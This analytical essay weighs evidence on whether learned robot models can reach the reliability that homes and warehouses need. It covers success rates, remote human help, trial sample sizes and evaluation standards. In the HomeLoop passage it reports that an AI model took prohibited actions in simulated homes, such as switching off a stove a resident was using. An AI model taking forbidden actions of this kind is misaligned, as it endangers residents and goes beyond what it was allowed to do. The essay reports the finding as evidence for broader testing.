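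Autonomy also differs from success, since a robot that packs the wrong item without help still counts as autonomous. Ultra's staff correct orders when the model makes a mistake, which protects customers but means that the quality of the finished orders is partly the staff's work. The 96.4% autonomy rate is still impressive for a real warehouse shift, and it is the strongest published evidence that a learned model can do one job all day with modest help.

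Ultra's interventions also become training data for the next model. When Physical Intelligence opened its trial service to developers in October 2026, it said other companies that adapted its models work the same way. They collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. One start-up, Almond, repeated this loop for four days before its robot could smooth the edges of a small part. Some customers also had trouble with the network connection to the model, which runs in the cloud, and broader training data won't fix that.

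### Breadth, task data and practice

In these experiments, broad pretraining helped most where robots would otherwise have failed nearly every time. On Holson's tasks and in Figure's rented homes, it raised success rates from 0% or 9% to a little over half. In Toyota's trials, where the specialist already had enough demonstrations to work fairly well, the gain was smaller and was clearer under changed conditions. Broad training seems to bring a robot's success rate in unfamiliar surroundings closer to its rate in familiar ones, but it does much less to improve performance in familiar surroundings.

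The success rate in familiar conditions, which caps what breadth can achieve, rose when robots had more data for the job and again when they practiced. In Physical Intelligence's tests, every result of 90% or above came after practice on the task itself. Ultra's full shift used a model fine-tuned for the job. No robot in these experiments succeeded in at least 90% of measured trials at a place or on a job for which its developers had collected no data. Figure's 56% is the best controlled result for homes without local data, and its robot had still learned each chore elsewhere.

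The best reply in favor of broad training is that data from robots practicing specific jobs can help train later general models. π0.7 matched specialist models partly because it learned from recordings of those specialists at work. If the next general model is trained on data from hundreds of laundromats and warehouses, a new customer could benefit from adaptation already done for others. This is plausible, and the loop at Ultra is an early form of it. Reliability would then also depend on how many robots are already working, which a video of a new skill doesn't show.

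These findings make breadth partial evidence of reliability. The hypothetical forecaster, who gives breadth a 90% chance and the rest a 20% chance if breadth arrives, can now reconsider the 20%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she would expect controlled tests to show gains like these 95% of the time if reliability is going to follow breadth by 2035, and half the time if it isn't, because success rates could rise to 60% and stall. The likelihood ratio is 1.9, which raises her 20% to 32% and her forecast from 18% to 29%, a larger increase than the 8 points she added after the video.

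She should reverse a little of this update if she had expected somebody to show a high success rate in unfamiliar homes by now. Her counterpart, who began with 80%, had already assumed the common cause. The same likelihood ratio raises the counterpart's forecast from 72% to only about 80%.

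## How far measured performance is from what homes and workplaces need

The forecaster now gives reliability a 32% chance of following breadth, and that estimate should depend partly on how far today's robots are from what buyers need. If the best robots fall just short, a few more years of ordinary engineering could close the gap. If they make ten times too many mistakes, or stop every few minutes, 32% may be too high. The gap varies a lot between jobs and depends on how much each mistake costs whoever has to fix it.

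### How many failures a buyer can live with

A home robot that does five chores a day and only just meets Manifold's 95% standard fails about 1.75 times a week. At 99% it fails about once in 20 days.

A warehouse needs a higher success rate because its robot makes far more attempts. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that Ultra's packing robot handles 165 packages an hour. At a slightly lower rate of 150 items an hour, a robot handles 1,200 items in an eight-hour shift, so a 99% success rate means 12 failures per shift. In the table, a remote helper takes two minutes to fix each failure.

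| Success rate | Failures per week at home | Failures per packing shift | Packing robots per helper, at most | Helper's time per item packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.5 | 120 | 2 | 12 seconds |
| 95% | 1.75 | 60 | 4 | 6 seconds |
| 99% | 0.35 | 12 | 20 | 1.2 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.035 | 1.2 | 200 | 0.12 seconds |

At 99% reliability, a packing robot needs help 1.5 times an hour. At an average of two minutes per fix, that takes three minutes of a helper's time, so one helper can serve at most 20 robots. In practice the number is lower, because several robots can be stuck at once. The standard queueing model for repair work assumes that stops come at random and fixes vary in length. Under this model, if a helper had 20 robots, a stopped robot would wait five or six minutes for help on average, and about three of the 20 would be stopped at any moment. With ten robots, the wait falls to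 a little over a minute.

The last column shows whether the robot saves any labor. If a fraction *p* of attempts succeed and each failure takes *h* seconds to fix, people spend an average of (1 − *p*) × *h* seconds per item. For the robot to save labor, this must be less than *w*, the time a person would need to do the item by hand, so the failure rate must be below *w*/*h*.

The benchmark paper *PhAIL* reports that a person takes about 2.7 seconds to move a small item from one bin to another. If a person needs two minutes to fix each robot failure, the robot must fail less than 2.25% of the time to save human time. At a 95% success rate, it would use more human time than doing the job by hand. If a helper could fix each failure in 20 seconds, the limit would rise to 13.5%. A company can therefore gain as much from fixing failures faster as from making them less frequent.

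Counting only the time a robot saves gives an absurd answer at home. If loading the dishwasher takes a person ten minutes and correcting a badly loaded one takes five, even a robot that always failed would save time. Owners also care whether they have to be at home when the robot gets stuck and whether it breaks anything.

### Where robots reach 99%

Rivière and Denain rated the 14 tasks in their review for Epoch AI on a five-step scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment". The table shows their findings for six of the tasks as of February 2026, with laundry split into napkins and clothes.

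| Task | Rating | Best success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Above 99%, possibly 99.9% | Close to a person's |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | 95% over one hour | About four times slower than a person |
| Folding laundry: napkins | Validated in lab (all basic laundry) | 99.4% over 24 hours, no interventions | About 60% of a person's |
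| Folding laundry: clothes | Validated in lab (all basic laundry) | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | At least ten times slower for jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | No figure; often fails on the first try | Slow |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot has done the whole task | Dishwasher part about 40% slower than a person |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | A sandwich took 2.5 times as long |

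The figures of 99% and above come from jobs where the robot repeats nearly the same action. Warehouse robots handle thousands of types of objects, but they only pick them up and put them down. The napkins were all alike. The Chinese battery maker CATL also claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs.

A narrow task doesn't guarantee a high success rate. Google DeepMind collected 2,000 demonstrations of an easy version of lacing a shoe, and its robot succeeded 70% of the time. On a messier version, with 3,000 demonstrations, it succeeded 40% of the time.

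The napkin figure comes from Dyna Robotics, a Californian start-up whose robots fold laundry for businesses. Dyna Robotics (2025) presented its DYNA-1 model as the first to reach a level of performance and autonomy suitable for widespread commercial use. At Monster Laundry, Dyna's robot has since folded over 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed the quality check. The remaining 1% comes to about 22 towels a day, which staff could refold in a few minutes, so 99% is good enough for this job.

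That figure wouldn't be much help to a family buying a robot to fold its clothes. In a 30-item load, a robot with a 95% success rate leaves one or two badly folded items, and one with a 75% rate leaves seven or eight. An owner might accept the first robot, but would probably give up on the second and fold everything herself.

Robots are further from meeting household needs in the kitchen. Rivière and Denain's task consists of loading and starting the dishwasher, putting clean things away, and clearing debris from the cooking surfaces. Figure's robot gave the most complete demonstration of the dishwasher part, including adding detergent, but it handled only larger items and no forks or knives. If success means an empty counter, its success rate is zero for any load that includes them.

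General-purpose language models have done worse still with dishes. In November 2026, the firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them write code to control a simulated humanoid. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, the models placed five dishes in the rack across 90 dishwasher trials and got no laundry into the washing machine. In a separate test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine broke it at least once, although the researchers had told them it was fragile. The main problem was grasping. These models weren't trained as robot controllers and the robot was simulated, so the test shows little about what a fine-tuned VLA can do.

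Some companies claim to have combined breadth with high reliability. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports the company Generalist's claim that its model "crosses into production-level success rates" on a broad range of skills. So far this is only the developer's claim about its own product, but if independent testers confirmed it, it would be the best counterexample to the pattern in Epoch AI's table.

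Dyna Robotics makes a smaller claim for its newer model, DYNA-2, saying that more pretraining alone raised success on high-precision manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%. That large improvement supports the expectation that broad training will bring reliability. But a robot handling 150 items an hour with 85% success would need 45 minutes of a helper's time every hour, assuming each failure takes two minutes to fix.

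Most published success rates are also less exact than they look. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a robot that succeeds in 90% of 70 attempts could have a true success rate from 80.5% to 95.9%. In the home with five chores a day, that range runs from about one failure a day to one every five days.

### Long chores and second attempts

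If each of *n* independent steps succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing them all is *pⁿ*. A robot that racks each dish with 99% reliability therefore completes only 79% of 24-dish loads. This is one reason robots can be good at picking up objects but poor at kitchen chores.

Recovery helps more when the robot can correct a larger share of its errors. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues tested three skills on the first try and with retries allowed.

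| Skill | First try | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 81% | 91% |
| Picking up | 83% | 90% |
| Closing | 96% | 98% |
| All three in a row, if independent | 65% | 80% |

The last row is a calculation for a chore such as fetching a jar, in which the robot opens a cupboard, picks up the jar and closes the door. Retries corrected between 40% and 53% of first-try failures. Halving the errors at each step lets a robot do a chore about twice as long with the same overall success rate, so a developer can make a robot capable of much longer chores by improving recovery alone.

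Retries take time, however, so recovery turns some failures into delays. Dyna faced this tradeoff while developing its napkin robot. Its engineers trained DYNA-1 to detect and correct its own errors, such as pulling several napkins off the stack at once. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that the robot went from needing frequent help to working eight hours alone, then 24 hours alone with limited throughput, and finally 24 hours with high throughput.

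Retrying cannot fix some mistakes. Rivière and Denain point out that timing makes errors in cooking unrecoverable, and a second attempt cannot mend a broken glass. A robot may also fail the second time for the same reason as the first. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve and would have been too wide on every attempt. Assuming that attempts are independent therefore overstates how much retries help when the cause of the failure is still there.

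### How slow the robots are

Speed requirements are easiest to state for workplaces, where a manager can compare the robot with the person who does the job now. The company Positronic Robotics chose the measurements in *PhAIL* for this comparison. Its announcement, *Introducing PhAIL*, says that nobody was measuring what operations teams care about, namely "throughput, reliability, and consistency over hundreds of runs".

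The team tested four publicly available models on one robot arm, which had to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. They first fine-tuned all four on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours in total, because none could do the job otherwise. A scheduler picked the next model at random, and the operator didn't know which one was running. People also did the job by steering the same arm with the same gripper and cameras, which makes the comparison fair.

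The people steering the arm averaged 10.5 seconds per item. The two best models, an open version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, averaged about 77 seconds, roughly seven times as long. The data showed no clear difference between the two. No model reached 19% of the human rate on any of the four objects.

The sevenfold gap reflects failures as well as slowness. An item that the robot loses or hasn't moved after 240 seconds counts as 240 seconds in the average. A robot that moved 80% of items in 37 seconds each and never moved the rest would average about 78 seconds, close to the averages of the two best models. After 30 seconds, GR00T had moved the item in 51% of cases and π0.5 in 47%. Both models also had to be stopped for safety in 4.2% of runs, not counting dropped items.

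An earlier presentation by the same company, *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), gave worse figures for April. The best model had 5% of human throughput and needed a person to intervene about every four minutes. That 5% is probably relative to a person picking by hand, who is about four times faster than a person steering the robot arm. A manager deciding whether to replace a worker needs the comparison with hand picking.

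These results may understate what a determined developer could achieve, because the team used each model's default training recipe without tuning it for the job. Moving the camera and bins to the opposite side also changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 percentage points. RoboHorizon reports a packing rate equal to one item every 22 seconds for Ultra's robot, which its developers adapted to one job over a longer period.

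Control software can slow a robot down regardless of the model's skill. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which a group called Robocurve had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, control physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, the model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then changed the software so that the model could adjust movement speeds and send several commands at once. The same model succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes, and the cost of running the AI fell from about $164 to $13 per attempt.

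New software alone made the robot four times faster, which is encouraging, but four minutes is still a long time to stand up three bottles. The result is weaker evidence about reliability, because ten successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%.

Astra's results on another benchmark show why a general-purpose model's ranking is a poor guide to its speed or dexterity. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, briefly had the highest average score on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks. It did very well on tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging digits to make the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. Specialized robot models had the opposite strengths, and adding a couple more precision tasks could have changed which model ranked first.

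### Working with nobody standing by

A robot has to work alone for as long as its owner wants to be away. If stops come at random, with an average of *M* hours between them, the chance of getting through *H* hours without one is *e*^(−*H*/*M*). A family that leaves for eight hours and wants the robot to manage without help on nine days out of ten needs a robot that averages about 76 hours between stops. The best model in Positronic's April results averaged four minutes.

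Dyna's napkin run is the best published measurement of long operation without help. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) describes two arms taking napkins from a stack, folding each one four times and putting it in a bin. They folded more than 850 in 24 hours with no interventions. SiliconANGLE's *Dyna Robotics debuts DYNA-1 foundation model powering robots* (2025) gives the figure as more than 700 and calls the run an internal test. Dyna told the outlet that many models hit errors a few hours into a shift and need a person to fix them.

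A success rate of 99.4% means the robot misfolded about five of the 850 napkins. It carried on after each one without human help, so a run with no interventions can still include failures. But someone would have had to refold those napkins before a restaurant used them. If interventions include any human action needed to finish the job properly, the run had about five, or one every five hours, which is still very good.

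The run is also too short to establish the 76 hours the family needs. A robot that stopped every eight hours on average would have a 5% chance of running for 24 hours without stopping. Several such runs in a row, reported whether or not they went well, would be better evidence.

Robots working long shifts outside controlled jobs have usually had remote help from people. Rivière and Denain report that Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in company buildings for more than six months. The company says a person had to take remote control in many unusual situations.

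Unattended operation also depends on factors that no AI model controls. Understanding Robots reports that some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of place. A Fauna Robotics robot walked well on almost every surface but struggled on one very high-friction carpet, and its developers then bought many carpets.

### What remote help means for NEO

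1X's humanoid NEO is the clearest example of a household robot sold with remote human help. 1X states in its FAQ that NEO "works autonomously by default", according to TBPN Digest's *1X NEO home robot launches at 20k* (2025). For chores NEO doesn't know, the customer can schedule a 1X employee in the US to guide it remotely.

Early testing didn't match that description. Wall Street Journal reviewer Joanna Stern confirmed that people were steering the robot throughout her demonstration, TBPN Digest reports. Particle News' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* adds that the Journal found it slow and error-prone, and that 1X's staff would carry out most tasks at launch. One demonstration in 2025 is weak evidence about the product that customers receive later, but a robot described as autonomous should be able to pass such a test.

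In January 2026, 1X (2026) announced a new model that lets NEO turn "any request into an AI capability on demand", even with objects and places it has never encountered. This is a claim about task breadth, and a buyer would still need to know how often requests succeed and how often a person has to take over. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that 1X hadn't specified which functions would work fully autonomously.

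Customers' experience will take longer to collect. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that a factory in Hayward, California, is in full production and that 1X plans to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026. 1X's *NEO Factory* page says that some people who have ordered will get their robot this year and others later.

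NEO can be useful even when an employee operates it remotely. Some customers may not mind that a person loaded their dishwasher this way, although others will object to a stranger seeing their kitchen through the robot's cameras. In a forecast of unattended operation, though, a chore steered by an employee counts as an intervention from start to finish. Counting such chores as the robot's own work would overstate how close these robots are to working alone.

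1X needs NEO to do more by itself because paying people to steer it is expensive. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, the $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 25 hours of steering, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left to cover the cost of the robot. If steering takes four times as long as working by hand, as in Positronic's bin-picking test, those 50 minutes would accomplish only as much housework as a person could do by hand in about 12 minutes.

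Each remote worker could cover many more homes by only fixing the robots' mistakes. Suppose a robot does five chores a day, succeeds at 95% of them by itself and needs ten minutes of remote help for each failure. It would need an average of two and a half minutes of help a day, so one person on an eight-hour shift could cover at most 192 homes. Moving from steering the robot to occasionally helping it would therefore make the subscription profitable. 1X says the steered sessions speed up this change by providing training data, which is plausible because Weave and Ultra also improved their robots with data from customer sites.

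### When long hours make up for slow work

Rivière and Denain's argument about long hours holds in a workplace if a robot working *H* hours a day at a fraction *s* of human speed matches a person's eight-hour shift, which requires *s* × *H* to be at least 8. Over the 20 hours a day they assume, the robot has to reach 40% of human speed.

Dyna's napkin robot passes this test. The company's robots run up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries, according to heise online, and at 60% of human speed, 16 hours equals 9.6 hours of a person's work. But the 60% figure may be too high. The robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds. If that is 60% of human speed, a person would take about a minute per napkin, which seems slow for four folds.

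Long hours also require a robot that can work unattended. Suppose a robot starts work in the evening, stops at its first problem and waits for someone to arrive in the morning. Over a night of *H* hours, its expected working time is *M* × (1 − *e*^(−*H*/*M*)), where *M* is the mean number of hours it works before a problem. The table assumes a 12-hour night.

| Average time between interventions | Expected working time before morning |
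|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 8 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 24 hours | 9.4 hours |
| 76 hours | 11.1 hours |

The 40-minute row is for the packing robot with a 99% success rate, assuming every failure stops it. Its owner would get 40 minutes of work out of a 12-hour night. The napkin robot kept working by dropping bad napkins in the bin. That works when a failed item can be put aside, but not when a household robot gets its arm caught in a drawer.

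Battery life limits some robots as well. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) reports that NEO runs for four hours on a charge. If charging took as long as working, NEO could work 12 hours a day. At a fifth of human speed, it would do 2.4 hours of a person's housework in that time, which many families would be happy with.

Most housework has no deadline, so a robot that takes three hours to fold 30 shirts is nearly as useful as Dyna's improved model, which folds about 40 an hour. Cooking is an exception, since food burns if the robot is too slow. So are tasks that someone is waiting on, such as clearing the table before guests sit down.

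When the owner isn't there to help, a company can pay remote helpers to work through the night. A fleet of 20 packing robots with a 99% success rate would keep one helper almost fully occupied on every shift. At a 95% success rate, the same fleet would need at least five helpers per shift.

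## Evidence that would justify a larger update

The more often an announcement would appear even if dependable robots weren't coming, the less it should raise a forecast. A forecaster can estimate that frequency before she sees an impressive video.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that another forecaster gives a 20% chance that by 2035 a company will sell a robot that does a home's laundry, dishes and tidying at a useful speed with nobody standing by. In 100 imagined futures, this milestone arrives in 20. He expects a broad demonstration, with one robot attempting dozens of chores from plain instructions, by the end of 2028 in 90% of the futures with the milestone and 60% of those without it. The second figure is high because a robot can attempt many chores and still fail too often to sell. The demonstration would therefore appear in 18 futures with the milestone and 48 without, so seeing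 it should raise his forecast to 18 out of 66, or about 27%.

A successful long unattended trial should raise his forecast much further, from 20% to about 71%. He expects a robot to pass such a trial by the same date in 50% of the futures with the milestone but in only 5% of those without it, because a robot that works alone for weeks in strangers' homes has overcome most of what could stop the product. Out of 100 futures, that gives 14 with a successful trial, 10 of which reach the milestone.

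He can get the same answers by multiplying odds. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25 to 1. The demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which gives odds of 0.375, or 27%. The trial has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.05 = 10, which gives odds of 2.5, or 71%.

If no robot passes such a trial by the end of 2028, he should also lower his forecast to about 12%, because 10 of the 86 futures without a successful trial still reach the milestone.

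He also shouldn't multiply by 1.5 for every company that releases a similar video. Doing so five times would take him to 65%, but all five videos may exist because many companies can now train VLAs to do a wide range of tasks. After seeing one, he should expect the others whether or not the milestone is coming.

### When breadth would be strong evidence

The 60% depends on what the forecaster thinks would prevent the milestone. Let *f* be the share of futures without the milestone in which robots lack breadth. In those futures, he might still see a convincing broad demonstration 10% of the time, through luck or staging. In the other futures without the milestone, robots have breadth but are too unreliable, slow or expensive, and he would see the demonstration 90% of the time, the same as if the milestone were coming. The chance of seeing it without the milestone is then 0.9 − 0.8*f*, and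 the likelihood ratio is 0.9/(0.9 − 0.8*f*).

| Share of failures due to lack of breadth | Likelihood ratio of a broad demonstration | Forecast, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20% |
| 37.5% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 75% | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 5 | 56% |

People who think breadth was the main obstacle can therefore justify large updates after broad demonstrations. They disagree with the others about *f*, and controlled tests provide direct evidence on it. Figure's robot had broad pretraining and had learned its three chores, yet it failed 44% of attempts in unfamiliar homes. Each result like this makes a high *f* less plausible.

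### How many attempts a trial needs

A trial gives a high likelihood ratio only if a dependable robot is much more likely to pass it than a mediocre one. If a robot fails a fraction *p* of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence once this chance is below 5%, which takes about 3/*p* attempts without a failure.

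The table adds the number of attempts required if the robot fails once or twice.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The same arithmetic applies to other systems. *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a reconnaissance rover, also arrives at 59, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also arrives at 2,995 for software that reads bank statements and invoices. A lower confidence level requires fewer attempts. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 are enough to rule out a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence.

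A household robot that does five chores a day would need 12 days to make 59 attempts, two months to make 299 and about 20 months to make 2,995. The packing robot that handles 1,200 items a shift would make 2,995 attempts in two and a half shifts. This is one reason to expect good evidence of 99.9% reliability from warehouses long before homes.

A longer trial may be better for a company with a good robot. A robot that fails 1% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 attempts without a failure. If the company plans 124 attempts and allows two failures, the same robot passes 87% of the time, while a robot that fails 5% of the time still passes less than once in 20 trials. *CORE-RL* suggests starting small and adding attempts only while the robot could still pass, which saves money on bad robots. The company has to set the rules for adding attempts beforehand, because the 95%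 confidence no longer holds if it can stop whenever the results look good.

Most robot studies are much too small to provide this evidence. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 582 papers on these models and found that many tests on real robots have only 10 to 20 attempts per task. Only 16.7% of the papers gave confidence intervals or a similar measure of uncertainty, and that share has not grown since 2023. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a success rate near 90% measured over 10 attempts is uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way.

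Song and colleagues recommend at least 50 attempts per task, which would be a big improvement. But according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, a perfect score in 50 attempts only shows that the failure rate is below 5.8%, which is not quite enough to show that it is within the 5% limit in Manifold's household question. Comparing models takes even more attempts. The survey estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent attempts with each model.

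### Why repeated attempts in one home count for less

These sample sizes assume that each attempt is independent, but attempts in the same home share the same furniture and lighting. If a robot can open a difficult drawer in one home, it will probably open it every time, so 300 successes there are little evidence that it can open a drawer in another home.

*HomeLoop* (2026) shows that results from one home can be misleading. In this simulation of household robots and connected appliances, the AI model Gemma passed 42.0% of 174 tests in ten further homes. It would have passed 60.3% if each task had gone as it did in the main house. Compared with the main-house results, 40 expected passes became failures and 8 expected failures became passes. Of the 11 tasks Gemma had passed in the main house, it failed nine in at least one other home. A scripted program completed all 174 tests, so none was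 impossible.

Testing in the further homes also exposed dangerous behavior that a company testing only in the main house would have missed. Gemma did nothing prohibited in the main run, but it made prohibited interventions in 15 episodes elsewhere. In seven of the eight homes with a cooking task, it switched off the stove while a resident was using it.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clustered data. If a trial makes *m* attempts in each home and has *n* attempts in total, it is worth roughly

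*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent attempts, where *ρ* measures how alike the results within a home are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Figure made 420 attempts in 30 homes, an average of 14 per home. If *ρ* were 0.2, an invented value, these would be worth about 117 independent attempts. With the same *ρ*, 300 attempts in a single home would be worth about five, and no number of further attempts there could bring the total above five.

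Six attempts in each of 100 homes would provide as much statistical information as 300 independent attempts, just enough to rule out a 1% failure rate if the robot never failed. Making 25 attempts per home would take about four times as much work but provide only 44% more information. Money is therefore better spent on more homes than on more attempts in each.

### What the trial should include

For a household robot, a good trial would take place in homes where the developer has never collected data, and would give the robot whole chores with objects it hasn't seen. The software would stay the same throughout, and the published results would include every attempt. Observers with no stake in the company would time the robot at its real speed and record all human help, on site or remote. A trial of a warehouse robot would work the same way, with warehouses in place of homes and orders in place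 of chores.

Figure's trial in September 2026 is the closest match so far. The table compares them, using the accounts by Infobae, Леви and Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

| Requirement | Figure's trial |
|---|---|
| Unseen homes and objects | Met: 30 homes, and an AI model with human review checked that the objects were new |
| Whole tasks | Met: no partial credit |
| Fixed software | Met: one version per chore, chosen without using results from the trial |
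| Every attempt counted | Apparently met: 237 successes in 420 attempts |
| Real speed | Partly met: time limits, but generous ones |
| Interventions logged | Partly met: a safety intervention counted as a failure, but people reset the scene before each attempt |
| Independent observers | Not met: the company ran the trial |

Resetting the scene was reasonable because Figure wanted to compare two models under the same conditions, but it hides the small errors that would build up in a home.

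Counting every attempt matters for speed as well as success. Suppose a robot folds T-shirts in two minutes and jeans in ten, and gets equal numbers of each. Its average time is six minutes. A worse robot that folds T-shirts just as fast but gives up on all jeans would average two minutes on the items it completed. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulation of factory jobs, therefore reports completion times alongside failed, timed-out and unfinished jobs. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), an industrial simulation, distinguishes the number of products a robot has the chance to handle from the number it handles properly. If a conveyor belt brings a product every four seconds, the robot has 900 chances an hour, but if it handles 60% of them properly, it produces only 540 good products.

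*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) provides a reason to require fixed software in the trial, even though the company will keep improving its robot afterwards. The paper studied failure monitors, programs that watch a robot and raise an alarm when an attempt seems to be going wrong, using 434 recorded attempts by robot arms running four VLAs. On the task it had learned, a monitor gave a failing attempt a higher risk score than a successful one 62% of the time. After a switch to another task and another version of the robot's software, this fell to about 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

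The switch changed both the task and the software, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Jadhav and colleagues raised the figure to about 66% by letting the monitor learn from the outcome of each attempt. Still, the drop shows that a safety system that worked during a trial may stop working after the robot changes. A company that updates its software should therefore repeat at least a smaller version of the trial, and a forecaster shouldn't add up successes across versions as if one robot had achieved them.

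Independent observers are the hardest part to arrange. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes one way to involve them. The people deploying each robot proposed measurements, and a panel from several disciplines revised them in a workshop. The panel then spent a day watching each robot under laboratory conditions before further tests in realistic places. The robots included a talking robot that stayed at its charging station and an outdoor cleaning machine, so the results have little bearing on housework. The same procedure would still work for testing household robots.

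Other shared tests already exist for robot arms. Song and colleagues describe RoboArena, in which evaluators at seven universities made 612 blind pairwise comparisons of seven models. RoboChallenge keeps ten robots that entrants control over the internet, and ManipulationNet has participants use the same kits of objects and checks their videos and logs. These tests make it much harder for a developer to choose favorable conditions, but they leave out most of what a household forecast needs. RoboChallenge's first 30 tasks all take place at a fixed table, and a model can rank high in RoboArena and still fail often, because the ranking is based on which models evaluators preferred.

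A robot is not operating unattended while observers are in the room. The company could supervise the first days in each home, then leave cameras running and score the recordings afterwards. After those first days, nobody would watch live, and the robot would have to call for help itself.

### The one-hour continuous run

Tommoro Robotics' *Habilis-β*, published in February 2026, provides the closest thing to a standard for measuring success, throughput and interventions together. The robot repeats a task for an hour while people record each success and each intervention. Tasks per hour is the number of successes, and the mean time between interventions is the length of the run divided by the number of interventions. An intervention is counted when the robot exceeds the time limit for one cycle, even if it is still trying, or when the operator stops it, for example with the emergency stop.

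In the test on a real humanoid, the robot picked one item from each of two bins, each holding over 100 jumbled objects, and dropped both into a box moving past on a conveyor belt. All the models ran under the same rules.

| Model and training data | Success rate | Tasks per hour | Mean time between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ordinary demonstrations | 19.6% | 19 | 46 seconds |
| GR00T N1.5, ordinary demonstrations | 33.0% | 33 | 54 seconds |
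| GR00T N1.5, play and continuous data | 57.7% | 63 | 78 seconds |
| π0.5, play and continuous data | 67.5% | 79 | 95 seconds |
| Habilis-β | 82.7% | 124 | 137 seconds |

The "continuous" data came from people steering the robot through many cycles without stopping, so it included the transitions between attempts. The "play" data came from people handling objects with no set task. Together they more than tripled π0.5's success rate without a change of model. This suggests that today's robots are unreliable partly because demonstrations stop after one success, which developers can fix.

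A speed test in simulation shows why the three measures should be reported together. Tommoro Robotics trained its model to move quickly through open space and slow down near objects. Tasks per hour rose from 250 to 573 and the success rate rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, but the mean time between interventions fell from 72 seconds to 39. The faster robot needed help almost twice as often, which the first two figures alone would not have shown.

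The hour was long enough to measure these robots, because even the best one needed about 26 interventions, but it would be too short for a reliable one. The formula also fails if the robot needs no help, since it divides by zero. If interventions come at random, *T* hours without one give 95% confidence only that the average gap between them is at least about *T*/3 hours. One hour without an intervention therefore supports an average of at least 20 minutes. The family that wanted nine trouble-free eight-hour absences out of ten needed an average of 76 hours, and demonstrating that would take an intervention-free run of about 228 hours, or nine and a half days.

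Two of the rules helped struggling models. Staff shuffled the bins by hand after five interventions in a row, and refilled nearly empty bins after three failures in a row. An operator also watched throughout and reset the robot after each failure. The result is evidence about success and throughput, but not about unattended operation.

### Deployment-evidence cards

In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando proposes that every robot paper include a short "deployment-evidence card" listing details that readers now have to search the paper for, such as who reset the bins. Ando, who works at Panasonic's research center in Singapore, modeled the card on the documents that AI developers publish about their models and datasets.

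The card would name the robot, the site, the length of the evaluation and the number of attempts. It would count human interventions by type and report setup effort, computer delays, energy use, the safety monitor, the fallback when something goes wrong and the conditions the robot can't handle. Some entries cover labor that success rates don't measure, such as steering the robot remotely and working out what it was doing before helping it. Researchers would write "not measured" for anything they hadn't measured. Ando argues that "an unmeasured dimension is not a failed dimension", so a small laboratory can fill in the card honestly without running a factory trial.

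For the packing test in *Habilis-β*, part of the card might look like this.

| Entry | Packing test |
|---|---|
| Robot and computer | RB-Y1 humanoid with two-finger grippers; model runs on the robot |
| Duration and attempts | One hour, about 150 attempts |
| Success rate | 82.7% |
| Interventions | About 26, each a timeout or an operator's stop |
| Data from the same job | About 10 hours |
| Transfer to another site | Not measured |
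| Performance after a software update | Not measured |

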